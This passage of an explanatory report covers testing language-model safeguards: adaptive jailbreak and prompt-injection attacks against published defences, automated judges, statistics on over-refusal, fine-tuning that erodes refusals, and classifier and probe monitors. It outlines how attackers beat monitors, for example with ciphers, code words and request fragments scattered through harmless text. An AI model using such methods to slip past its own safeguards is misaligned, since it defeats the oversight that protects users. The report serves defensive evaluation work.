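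Next, the researchers tried adversarial training. They added ten of these suffixes at random to half of the training questions and trained the models further. They then ran the search again on the models from before this extra training to find ten new suffixes. When tested on these, the retrained models kept the rule 100% of the time.

Many evaluations would have stopped there, but the new suffixes were designed to break an earlier version of each model. When the researchers ran the search on the retrained models, the three models followed the rule 8.7%, 0% and 7.7% of the time. The search worked on one of them, Llama 2 7B Chat, only after the researchers removed the model's usual chat formatting from the search.

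The training did increase the computation the attack required. For one of the models, the search originally needed a 20-token suffix and 100 steps. After fine-tuning, it needed at least 100 tokens and more than 500 steps, and after adversarial training, it needed 300 tokens and 2,300 steps.

This is strong evidence that a perfectly clear rule and a perfect score on ordinary questions don't guarantee resistance to attack. It also shows that an attack can be new to a model and still be too easy a test. But the researchers had full access to the weights, so the experiment doesn't show that someone typing into a chat window could do the same. The models were also small and had learned the rule from a few thousand questions. A single word is enough to break this rule, whereas dangerous instructions have to continue for many sentences to be useful. The percentages therefore can't be applied to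 real harms.

### Twelve defences, attacked again

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) applied the same approach to twelve published defences. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

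Only two of the twelve defences, circuit breakers and RPO, were tested against jailbreaks. RPO adds specially tuned text to the prompt to discourage harmful answers. On requests from HarmBench, the best attack succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against circuit breakers.

In both cases, the best attack used a second language model as the attacker. In each session, the attacker had five rounds to propose a prompt, receive the reply and a score, and try again. The team ran 32 sessions for each request and used reinforcement learning to improve the attacker between sessions. The attacker also received a description of how the defence worked.

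The earlier attack that broke circuit breakers every time used inputs that nobody could type. This one used text, so it is harder to dismiss as unrealistic. But the attacker still had an advantage over an ordinary chat user, because the attack's score depended partly on the probability the model assigned to a harmful answer, which commercial chatbots don't normally show users.

The other ten defences were designed to stop *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as an email, to make it act against its user's wishes. These results show how much the choice of attack matters, though they don't measure how well a model refuses harmful requests. The table compares a fixed attack from the benchmark with a search in which a language model kept rewriting the hidden text for up to 800 queries. Each cell gives the fixed attack's success rate,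 then the search's.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% / 100% | 0% / 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28% / 99% | 0% / 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% / 95% | 0% / 69% |
| PromptGuard (separate detector) | 26% / 94% | 0% / 75% |
| PIGuard (separate detector) | 0% / 71% | 0% / 49% |
| MELON (runs the model twice and compares its actions) | 0% / 89% | 0% / 71% |

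The search succeeded against GPT-5 Mini without any defence in three-quarters of cases, and half of those successes took no more than 58 queries. The same undefended model would have looked perfectly safe if tested only with the fixed attack.

The table also shows that the search never reached the headline success rate of 90% against GPT-5 Mini, and that Spotlighting reduced the rate from 75% to 47%. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would overcome this resistance, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. PIGuard also helped, but with it Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without it.

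The team also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants beat every challenge, although most individual submissions failed. When MELON protected Gemini 2.5 Pro with its reasoning mode on, 0.4% of submissions succeeded, compared with 11.1% without MELON. MELON looks like an excellent defence by this measure, but participants still beat every challenge it protected. The rate per submission is also hard to interpret because the competition rewarded short attacks, so some participants were probably trying to shorten an attack that had already worked.

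People and the search both attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people, since up to several hundred tried each scenario and the search had one run. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. A tester who can afford it should therefore use both skilled people and automated attacks.

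These results don't show whether training makes attacks require more resources. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power and didn't try to measure how hard each defence was to break.

### Collecting and judging the replies

The model's settings can affect how it responds to an attack. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update about newer versions of the models in ChatGPT, reports safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting because that setting accounts for the vast majority of use. This makes sense for estimating everyday harm, but attackers can choose whichever setting is easiest to break, so a robustness test should cover several.

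The tester then has to decide which replies count as successful attacks. Human judgment is the usual standard, but people are too slow and expensive to rate thousands of replies, and they sometimes disagree. Most studies therefore use an automatic judge.

Mu compared six of these judges on two sets of replies that people had labelled. On the first set, 400 replies that included refusals, the best judge, JADES, agreed with the human labels on 92.3%, StrongReject on 89.5% and HarmBench's judge on 88.3%. The second set contained 330 replies, none of them outright refusals. JADES agreed with the labels on 95.2% of these and JailbreakBench's judge on 85.5%.

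JailbreakBench's judge gives a single verdict on the whole reply, while JADES divides the request into smaller questions, scores the answer to each one and combines the scores. For the honey cake recipe, JADES might check separately for the ingredients, the quantities and the oven temperature. A friendly reply that gave none of these would score badly, even if it sounded like a recipe.

A judge can produce a roughly correct success rate while being wrong about many individual replies. In the second set, people counted 73 of the 330 replies as successful attacks, or 22.1%. Mu's scores imply that JailbreakBench's judge counted about 85, or 25.8%, of which only about 55 were real successes. The totals were close because the judge's errors partly cancelled out: it wrongly counted about 30 replies as successes and missed about 18 real ones.

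When real successes are rare, the errors no longer cancel out. The number of successes that a judge reports is:

reported successes = real successes × share recognised + failures × share mistaken for successes

Suppose a well-trained model gives 1,000 replies, of which 900 are clear refusals that any judge would classify correctly. Of the other 100, ten are harmful, so the true success rate is 1%. If JailbreakBench's judge made errors as often as it did in Mu's second set, it would detect about 75% of the real successes and wrongly count about 12% of the remaining 90 replies as successes. It would report about 18 successes, or 1.8%, more than half of them false. JADES would report about 13, or 1.3%. A poor judge could therefore hide much of the difference between a good model and a very good one.

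Judge errors also build up over repeated attempts. If a judge mistakes 1% of harmless replies for harmful ones, and a request counts as broken after any success in 100 attempts, then a request that never drew a harmful answer still has a 63% chance of being counted as broken. An automated attacker that learns from the judge's scores makes this worse, because it may find ways to fool the judge instead of the model. Nasr and colleagues saw their attacker raise its score by repeating the target phrase many times. They checked all successful attacks by hand to exclude such cases.

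Mu's ranking warrants some caution. JADES's developers built one of the two sets of replies, though JADES also came first on the other. Both sets are moderate in size and entirely in English. A judge that does well on jailbreak replies can also do badly on other text. The Purple Problem used HarmBench's judge to filter a model's answers to ordinary reading-comprehension questions, and the judge rejected 64.3% of the answers as harmful.

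### The margin of error

Even with a perfect judge, a small test can miss rare failures. Suppose the bakery's assistant resists 100 independent attempts. If its true failure rate were 3%, it would still have about a 5% chance of passing this test. The usual 95% confidence limit is therefore about 3%, not zero:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.03

This calculation treats the attempts as independent, but attempts on the same request are linked. If the tester makes ten attempts on each of 100 requests, the margin of error should reflect 100 requests, not 1,000 independent attempts. A common way to estimate it is the *bootstrap*, in which the tester repeatedly draws new samples from the results and measures how much the rate varies. The tester should draw whole requests, with all their attempts, to preserve the link. Luo and Gowda found that bootstrap estimates became less stable when harmful replies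 were rare, as they are in well-trained models.

A margin of error applies only to the attack the tester used. The adversarially trained purple models followed their rule on all 285 test questions, which would normally support a claim that they follow it at least 99% of the time. But against a suffix designed for them, they followed it less than 9% of the time. A larger sample would have narrowed the margin of error without revealing this weakness.

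### Reading a developer's own scores

Developers often test the model without its classifiers, so that the scores reflect the model's own behaviour. The table gives OpenAI's results for biology prompts.

| Prompts | Measure | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risk | Safe replies | 96.1% | 95.8% | 94.3% |
| Both helpful and harmful uses | Safe replies | 95.5% | 92.6% | 91.1% |
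| Benign | No wrongful refusal | 69.6% | 91.7% | 98.9% |

OpenAI describes the change from GPT-5.5 to Sol as a slight safety regression and a meaningful reduction in over-refusal. That is fair, but the regression looks larger in relative terms. Safe replies to the severe prompts fell by 1.5 percentage points, so unsafe replies rose from 4.2% to 5.7%, an increase of more than a third. Over-refusal fell much further, from 8.3% to 1.1%. The last row measures only whether the model wrongly refused, so a reply could pass and still contain mistakes about biology.

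OpenAI gives no sample size or margin of error with these scores. If it tested the two models on separate random samples of prompts, the 1.5-point decline would need about 1,600 severe prompts per model to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. The improvement in over-refusal would need only about 65 benign prompts per model. The improvement is therefore much more likely to be real than the decline, unless the test was large.

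The August update does report statistical significance, but a real decline can still fall short of significance. On difficult prompts about extremism, safe replies fell from 94.3% for the previous ChatGPT model to 90.6% for the new version of Sol, and OpenAI found no significant difference. These scores would fit an evaluation of only 53 prompts, with 50 safe replies from the old model and 48 from the new one. If the evaluation was that small, the new model's safe replies would have had to fall to about 42 for the difference to be significant on a standard statistical test.

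The biology prompts came from synthetic data, earlier attack exercises and real use. They form a fixed set, so the scores don't show what an attacker could achieve by adapting to Sol's replies. OpenAI tests that separately with jailbreak strategies from its own testers, which can involve probing the model and escalating over several turns. This test measures how often the model resists in the worst case, and Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.5.

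OpenAI calls these jailbreak results, including any apparent regressions, "directional rather than definitive". One reason it gives is that scores vary more when the attacker has many attempts, because both the model and the automatic judge have to withstand all of them. The caution is reasonable, but if the test is too imprecise to show that Sol became easier to jailbreak, it also can't rule that out.

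## Checking the model again after further fine-tuning

Companies often train a model further for their own tasks after it has passed its safety tests. Suppose the bakery trains its assistant on 1,000 past conversations in which staff took cake orders and the secret recipe never came up. The assistant may still become more willing to reveal the recipe, because the new training measures only how well it takes orders and includes no examples of refusing.

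A single training step shows how this can happen:

change in safety loss ≈ − η × (g_task · g_safety)

The safety loss is low when the model prefers safe answers to harmful ones. Each g lists how quickly a loss rises as each weight increases, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Suppose the model has two weights, g_task is (3, 1) and g_safety is (−2, 1). Their dot product is −5, so with η = 0.01 the step improves performance on the task but raises the safety loss by about 0.05. *Mitigating Fine-tuning Risks in LLMs via Safety-Aware Probing Optimization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of conflict in Llama 2 during training on harmless instructions. In many layers, the direction that improved performance on the task had a similarity of more than 0.3 to the direction that made harmful answers more likely, where 1 means identical.

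### Harmless data can weaken refusals

The best-known early evidence comes from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B Chat on popular collections of harmless examples, with one pass through each. Alpaca and Dolly contain general instructions with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct contains questions about images. GPT-4 then rated the models' replies to 330 harmful requests. The table shows the share of replies that got the worst possible rating, before and after the training.

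| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage to safety, while repeating the data more times did not necessarily make it worse. Protection consistently fell more for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other categories, so an average over all categories would understate the damage in these four.

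Both models are long out of date, but researchers still find the effect in newer ones. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary training on school mathematics problems substantially weakened refusals in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, though less than training on harmful data did. Deliberately fine-tuning a model to remove its refusals usually removes far more of them than fine-tuning on harmless data does.

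Researchers disagree about why refusals are so easy to lose. One explanation is that alignment is shallow, so later training can easily overwrite it. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several others, including the idea that a model tends to revert towards what it learned in its much larger pre-training. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless training disrupts the mechanism that turns safety knowledge into a refusal, which would explain why refusals are easy both to lose and to restore. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) supports this view with a study of models that process speech, which still detected harm internally after harmless training but refused less often.

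### Which features of the data matter

If some harmless datasets are riskier than others, a company could check its data before training. Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025), in *Accidental Vulnerability*, looked for warning signs by training Llama 3.1 8B on six datasets: Alpaca, three specialist collections (law, cybersecurity and electrical engineering) and, for comparison, two sets of harmful questions and answers. They then attacked each model with three automated methods.

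Across three attacks of 80 requests each, the original model gave harmful answers in 18.8% of cases on average. After training on any one of the four ordinary datasets, the rate was between 20.0% and 21.7%, and after training on the two harmful datasets it was 42.5% and 61.7%. The largest increase from ordinary data, which came from the legal and cybersecurity sets, amounts to only seven more harmful answers in 240 attempts. When Pandey and colleagues gave the models 400 harmful requests without any attack, ordinary training produced at most three more harmful answers.

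Several features of the datasets were associated with higher attack success:

| Feature of the training data | Correlation with attack success |
|---|---|
| Longer answers | 0.71 |
| More toxic prompts | 0.71 |
| More toxic answers | 0.70 |
| More varied vocabulary in prompts | 0.61 |
| More positive prompts | −0.66 |
| More varied vocabulary in answers | −0.71 |

These correlations are weak evidence about harmless data, because the two harmful datasets among the six account for most of the difference in attack success. Those two also had long answers, averaging 123 and 374 tokens compared with 56 for Alpaca. Length may therefore predict attack success only because the harmful answers happened to be long. Vocabulary probably adds little information, since longer texts repeat more words.

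The published p-values also make the evidence look stronger than it is. They match a calculation with 18 independent data points, one for each combination of dataset and attack, but there were only six datasets. With six data points, a correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and none of these correlations does. Pandey and colleagues also estimated causal effects, but they used the same six datasets, which can't separate the effects of features that occur together.

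The researchers repeated part of the experiment on Qwen 2.5 7B and Falcon 7B, using one attack. Fine-tuning on ordinary data raised the attack's success rate by at most 1.2 percentage points, while fine-tuning on harmful data raised it by 17.5 to 31.2 points. The study therefore supports removing harmful examples from training data, but gives a company little reason to worry about long answers.

### When the new task resembles the safety training

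Refusals may also be less durable when the new data resemble the examples that taught the model to refuse, as Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) propose in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*. For example, if the bakery used only messages about cakes to teach its assistant to refuse, then training it on cake orders would change its behaviour on the same kind of message where it had learned to refuse.

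Developers rarely publish their safety data, so Hsiung and colleagues did the safety training themselves. They started with base versions of Llama 2 and compared the model's activations on safety examples with its activations on the later task. Some models learned from the most similar examples, some from the least similar and some from a random selection. The researchers then trained each model on Alpaca or on SAMSum, a set of chat conversations with summaries. The table gives the share of unsafe replies from the 7-billion-parameter models after this further training.

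| Safety examples | Later task | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | Alpaca | 44.67% | 41.33% | 39.67% |
| 5,000 | SAMSum | 39.00% | 36.67% | 35.67% |
| 1,000 | Alpaca | 48.33% | 56.33% | 45.33% |
| 1,000 | SAMSum | 55.00% | 48.67% | 47.67% |

The least similar examples gave the most durable refusals in every row, as the theory predicts. But the differences are modest, and with 1,000 examples and Alpaca, randomly selected examples did worse than the most similar ones. The same exception appeared in the 13-billion-parameter model.

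The largest gap was 10.33 points, found for example in the larger model after training on SAMSum. It gave unsafe replies 80.33% of the time when taught with the most similar safety examples and 70.00% with the least similar. Some of that gap may have existed before the further training, because the larger models taught with similar examples already gave unsafe replies 16.67% of the time on average, compared with 10.33% for the others.

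The amount of safety data seems to matter at least as much as similarity. After further fine-tuning on Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on all of the nearly 7,800 safety examples gave unsafe replies 32.33% of the time, a lower rate than with any selection of 5,000 examples.

Hsiung and colleagues suggest that a company offering fine-tuning as a service could keep several safety-trained models and give each customer the one whose safety data least resembles the customer's fine-tuning data. Someone who downloads a single model can't do this, and usually can't measure the similarity either.

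### The form of the request matters

A test can also miss the damage if it uses only one form of harmful request. Jan, AlDahoul and colleagues (2024), in *Multitask Mayhem*, tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B with harmful requests to write text, write code, translate and classify. For the bakery, this would mean asking for the recipe outright and then asking for a French translation of it.

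Before further training, all three models refused every harmful request to write text. But GPT-4o-mini answered 91.8% of the harmful translation requests, and Llama answered 80.4% of the harmful classification requests. The models generally refused translation and classification requests least often, although Llama refused code requests less often than translation requests.

Jan and colleagues then trained the models on 1,000 harmless examples of one task at a time. Training on code weakened the models' safety the most. They also tried mixing in 200 safety examples, either from an existing collection that covers only text requests or from a new one that covers all four tasks. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered.

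| Model and request | Original | After code training | With text safety examples | With four-task safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, code | 12 | 48 | 12 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, translation | 91.8 | 95.9 | 44.9 | 6.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, classification | 51.8 | 60.7 | 10.7 | 8.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 39.2 | 90.2 | 60 | 14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, translation | 29.4 | 100 | 74 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, classification | 80.4 | 90.9 | 67.3 | 18 |

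The rate for requests to write text never rose above 4% in any of the three models, whatever the training task. A company that retested only with those requests would have concluded that almost nothing had changed.

The failures counted in these percentages aren't equally harmful. The judge counted any answer as a failure, but translating a hateful sentence is often legitimate, for instance when a moderator needs to understand it. There were only about 50 examples of each kind of request. Further training didn't always make the results worse, since Llama answered fewer of the harmful code and classification requests after training on summaries than before.

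These results seem to conflict with those of Pandey and colleagues, who found that ordinary data barely affected Llama 3.1 8B. The test requests may explain part of the difference, since Pandey and colleagues did not test translation or classification separately. Jan and colleagues also used a learning rate four times as high, and Pandey and colleagues stopped training once the loss reached a set level. A reassuring result from one company's training run is therefore weak evidence about another's, even if both start from the same model.

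### Limiting the damage

*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) sorts defences by whether they act before, during or after the further training. The original developer has to apply those that act before. A company adapting somebody else's model can mix in safety examples, restrict how the weights change or screen its data, and can try to repair the model afterwards.

Wu and colleagues compared several of these methods on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The table gives averages after training on Alpaca. The task score measures how closely the replies match reference answers, and higher is better.

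| Method | How it works | Harmful replies | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | No further training | 32.5% | 0.456 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | No protection | 37.4% | 0.516 |
| SAFT | Filters out suspect examples | 33.6% | 0.495 |
| SaLoRA | Restricts weight changes | 30.6% | 0.503 |
| SafeInstr | Mixes in safety examples | 26.2% | 0.511 |
| Lisa | Alternates task and safety training | 25.9% | 0.501 |
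| SAP | Steers each training step away from harm | 23.1% | 0.519 |

SAP is Wu and colleagues' method. Before computing each training step, it temporarily alters the model's activations so that moving the weights in a harmful direction would also make the task harder. It gave the best result, but each step took 1.09 seconds, compared with 0.39 for SafeInstr. The original models were already quite unsafe on this test, so the methods that finished below 32.5% had added some safety training as well as preventing a loss of safety, but none of them made the models reliably safe.

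**Mixing in safety examples** is the simplest option, but its effect depends heavily on the task. When Hsiung and colleagues made safety examples 3% of the training data, the rate of unsafe replies fell from 29.67% to 2.67% after fine-tuning on SAMSum, but only from 32.33% to 21.67% after fine-tuning on Alpaca. More examples don't always help. In Qi and colleagues' experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Alpaca, adding 250 safety examples reduced the share of worst-rated replies from 31.8% to 21.8%, but adding 1,000 reduced it only to 22.1%.

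*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes two ways to make the same approach more effective. One is to leave safety instructions out of the system prompt during training and restore them when the model is deployed. The other is to put a secret string of random tokens before each safety example, and later before every user's message, so that the model associates the string with safe behaviour. Hsiung and colleagues used the secret string to reduce the rate after Alpaca to 3.67%. The string works only while the provider controls what reaches the model, because anyone running a downloaded copy can leave it out.

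Safety examples can also cause over-refusal. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model came to refuse 32% to 36% of plain harmless prompts during safety training. Adding an equal number of harmless prompts worded like attacks cut this to between 14% and 17%, but it also raised the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 2.1% to 5.1% in the better of two versions. A company adapting a model would probably face a similar trade-off. Trying to reduce over-refusal by training only on harmless requests that the model used to refuse is also risky, because the model may become more willing to answer harmful requests too. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) investigates when this happens.

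**Restricting the weights** aims to keep further fine-tuning from changing whatever produces refusals. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes a method that compares each weight change with its projection onto a "safety subspace", a set of directions thought to preserve refusals. Suppose the change is (3, 4) and only the first direction is in the subspace. The projection is (3, 0), and its similarity to the original change is 0.6. If the threshold is 0.7, the similarity is too low and the method replaces the change with (3, 0). This protects refusals but discards part of what the model learned about the task.

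*Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) cites an analysis in which freezing the neurons that seemed most important for safety did not generally prevent later fine-tuning attacks. A more flexible approach adjusts the strength of the restriction during training. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) reports attack success rates of 1% to 9% across five models with such a method, while the models still learned the task. The training data were Alpaca mixed with 1% to 9% harmful examples, which made the test harder in that respect than one using only harmless data.

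**Screening the data** works well for openly harmful examples but is harder when every example looks harmless. *DataShield* (2026) describes methods that estimate an example's effect on the model from the loss, gradients or activations it produces. A company could then drop the riskiest examples, though it would lose some task data. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, the filtering method reduced harmful replies less than any other defence, perhaps because Alpaca contains few openly harmful examples.

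### What to test again

A model still needs retesting after further fine-tuning, even when one of these methods is used. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (January 2024) concluded that no available defence could guarantee safety after customisation, and models still give some harmful replies in the newer results.

The company should run the same tests on the model before and after the further training, with the system prompt it will actually use. Without the earlier results, it can't tell new damage from weaknesses the model already had. The tests should include harmful requests in the form of the new task and check for over-refusal, and the company should report the results for each category of harm separately. If it then changes the data or the learning rate and trains again, it has a different model, and the earlier results may no longer hold.

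Responsibility for the retest depends on how the company got the model. A provider that fine-tunes models on its own servers can test each one and withhold any that fails. With published weights, as Qi and colleagues point out, the original developer can require a test in the licence, but the company that fine-tuned the model has to carry it out.

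## Adding safeguards around the model

A safety classifier has only one task, so competing objectives are much less of a problem for it than for a model that also has to be helpful. It doesn't write the reply, so an instruction to open with an enthusiastic yes has little effect on it. A developer can also replace a classifier without retraining the main model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that the company trained within three weeks to block one way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards.

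Waiting for more capable models hasn't solved the problem. Davies presented results from a jailbreaking competition in which models' scores on a hard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in their robustness. He credits most of the recent progress to targeted investment, including separate classifiers.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, measured how much each layer contributes, using a sample of prompts from people who had attacked a guarded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On a model with no safety training, 16% of the prompts succeeded, and refusal training reduced this only to 14%. A classifier on the prompts cut it to 2%, and adding a second on the replies cut it to 0.5%. The starting rate is low because many attackers had reworded their questions so heavily that even an unrestricted model gave little harmful detail. Because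 the attackers were trying to beat all the layers at once, the comparison doesn't obviously favour the classifiers.

### Training a classifier from written rules

Sharma and colleagues call their safeguards *constitutional* because the safeguards are based on a constitution, a written list of what is and isn't allowed. For chemical weapons, the list allows explaining school chemistry and forbids helping to purify restricted chemicals. A bakery's list might allow advice on dry cakes and forbid giving the quantities in the honey cake.

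A language model without refusal training then writes thousands of requests and replies of both kinds. The researchers vary these by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also have a model invent further attacks. To limit over-refusal, they add harmless requests written by contractors. If a new threat appears, they can change the list, generate new examples and train again.

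The input classifier reads the prompt. As well as harmful requests, it blocks attempts to agree on a code, because the output classifier couldn't interpret a coded reply. The output classifier scores the reply after every token and stops it at the first token t where:

p(harmful | w₁, …, wₜ) > threshold

Suppose the bakery's assistant starts telling the bedtime story about the baker and her granddaughter. The score might be 0.02 when the baker lights the oven, 0.30 after the first exact quantity and 0.90 after the third. A threshold of 0.5 would stop the story before the recipe is complete, even though the request looked harmless.

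To test a prototype, Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that could get it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part. The researchers estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a range of 3,242 to 7,417, based partly on participants' own accounts of their hours. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers, and none contained more than five answers with similar detail.

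The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which was too much for a commercial product. Many of the better reports exploited weaknesses in the grading more than in the classifiers. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others got very long answers that scored well because of their length.

An improved version, built to block information about chemical weapons, was much more practical. It cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4% in Anthropic's test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts. The refusal rate for ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and computing costs rose by 23.7%.

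The public then had a week to attack a guarded model. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the same work, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Successful methods included ciphers, role-play and replacing dangerous words with innocent ones.

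The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from an automatic grader when an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker could find out only by trying the dangerous instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but on a live service it could have investigated users who kept triggering them. Even so, the result shows that a defence can withstand thousands of hours of attack by one group and still be broken by another within a week.

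### Reading both sides of the conversation

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found two weaknesses in the 2025 design. An attacker could scatter the pieces of a forbidden request through a long, harmless text and have the model reassemble them. The attacker could also have the model disguise its reply. In the bakery, a customer might tell the assistant to call flour "sand" and honey "varnish". The output classifier checks only the reply, which would look like advice on restoring furniture.

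These disguises can make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions when they were asked plainly, but only 49% and 32.3% under two such attacks. The difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's accuracy less.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair of classifiers with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the reply together with the prompt and can therefore detect that "varnish" means honey. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it answered more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the older design and two in 226,000 on the new one, a drop in the rate of about half.

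That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if the two designs were equally robust, the new one would still have two or fewer of the fifteen vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time by chance. The effort needed to find attacks also suggests that the new design is more robust, but that comparison rests on few cases too. The four attacks that got the older design to answer every question took an average of 27 hours each to find, and the only attack that did so against the new exchange classifier took 100 hours.

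The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the older pair. To save money, Cunningham and colleagues had a smaller classifier screen everything and pass only suspicious exchanges to the larger one. The cost per exchange is then:

cost = c₁ + f × c₂

Here c₁ and c₂ are the compute the small and large classifiers use per exchange, and f is the share of exchanges that the small one passes on. If the large classifier uses 1 unit, the small one uses about a third of that, and f is 10%, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The small classifier can raise many false alarms without annoying anyone, since a false alarm only sends the exchange to the large classifier. But the small classifier accounts for 77% of the compute because it reads every exchange.

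The final design replaces it with a *linear probe*, which uses activations that the main model has already computed:

z = w · a + b, and p(harmful) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The activations are a, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. For one mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. With c₁ close to zero and f at 5.5%, the computation required drops to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the previous figure.

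A single odd token can produce a high score, so training uses the average of z over 16 tokens. If one token scores 6 and the other fifteen score −2, the average is −1.5, which gives a probability of 0.18 and no alarm. If twelve tokens score 3 and four score −2, the average is 1.75 and the probability is 0.85. In live use, a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens serves the same purpose.

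The table compares the four designs. The first row is the 2025 design as rebuilt for the new study, and the costs are relative to that design.

| Design | Added computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small, then large exchange classifier | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
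| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is large and clear. Anthropic says the final system adds about 1% to the cost of running the model. The gain in robustness is less certain, because the last figure reflects a single vulnerability found in 198,000 attempts over about 1,736 hours. If robustness had not changed since the first row, a difference this large would still arise by chance about 15% of the time.

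The size of the drop in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%. Compared with the rebuilt version in the table, the drop is about a third, and both intermediate designs had lower refusal rates than the final one.

No tester found a universal jailbreak of the final system. Paid testers hadn't found one for the design in the third row either, but experts outside the bounty programme did, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. Whether a bounty programme finds a universal jailbreak therefore depends on the participants as well as the system.

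### One request through GPT-5.6's layers

OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.6 combine the same kinds of parts in a different order. A user with no special permission might ask GPT-5.6 Sol why an experiment with a respiratory virus keeps failing. OpenAI gives this kind of troubleshooting as an example of help it restricts, because it is useful both to legitimate researchers and to people trying to make a weapon.

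The first safeguard is Sol's own training, which may lead it to decline. If it starts to answer, classifiers check its activations for patterns that suggest harmful content is coming. When they find one, the service pauses the reply on the user's screen while a separate check examines the content, and the reply then either continues or stops permanently. OpenAI trains these classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ. It uses them on Sol and the mid-range Terra, but not on Luna, the cheapest of the three.

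All conversations also pass through a two-step monitor. A fast classifier first checks whether the conversation concerns biology or cybersecurity. The virus question does, so it goes to a slower *safety reasoner*, a language model trained to reason about OpenAI's policy. The reasoner identifies which category of threat the reply falls into, if any, and blocks the reply if that category is high-risk.

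Sorting by topic first helps against prompts that hide the user's purpose. If someone falsely claims to be a vaccine researcher, the conversation is still about viruses, so the reasoner will examine it anyway. Sorting is more vulnerable to prompts that hide the topic itself, for example with code words.

If the user really is a vaccine researcher, their institution can apply to a programme that gives vetted organisations more help with such work. The monitors stay on for those organisations but follow a more permissive policy. OpenAI also looks for patterns across conversations and can restrict accounts. According to its notes on the August 2026 update, OpenAI kept the same safeguards for the versions of Sol and Luna released then.

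### How much the monitors catch

OpenAI tested the two-step monitor on difficult examples that specialists had checked. *Recall* is the share of the examples needing a flag that actually got one:

recall = harmful examples flagged ÷ all harmful examples

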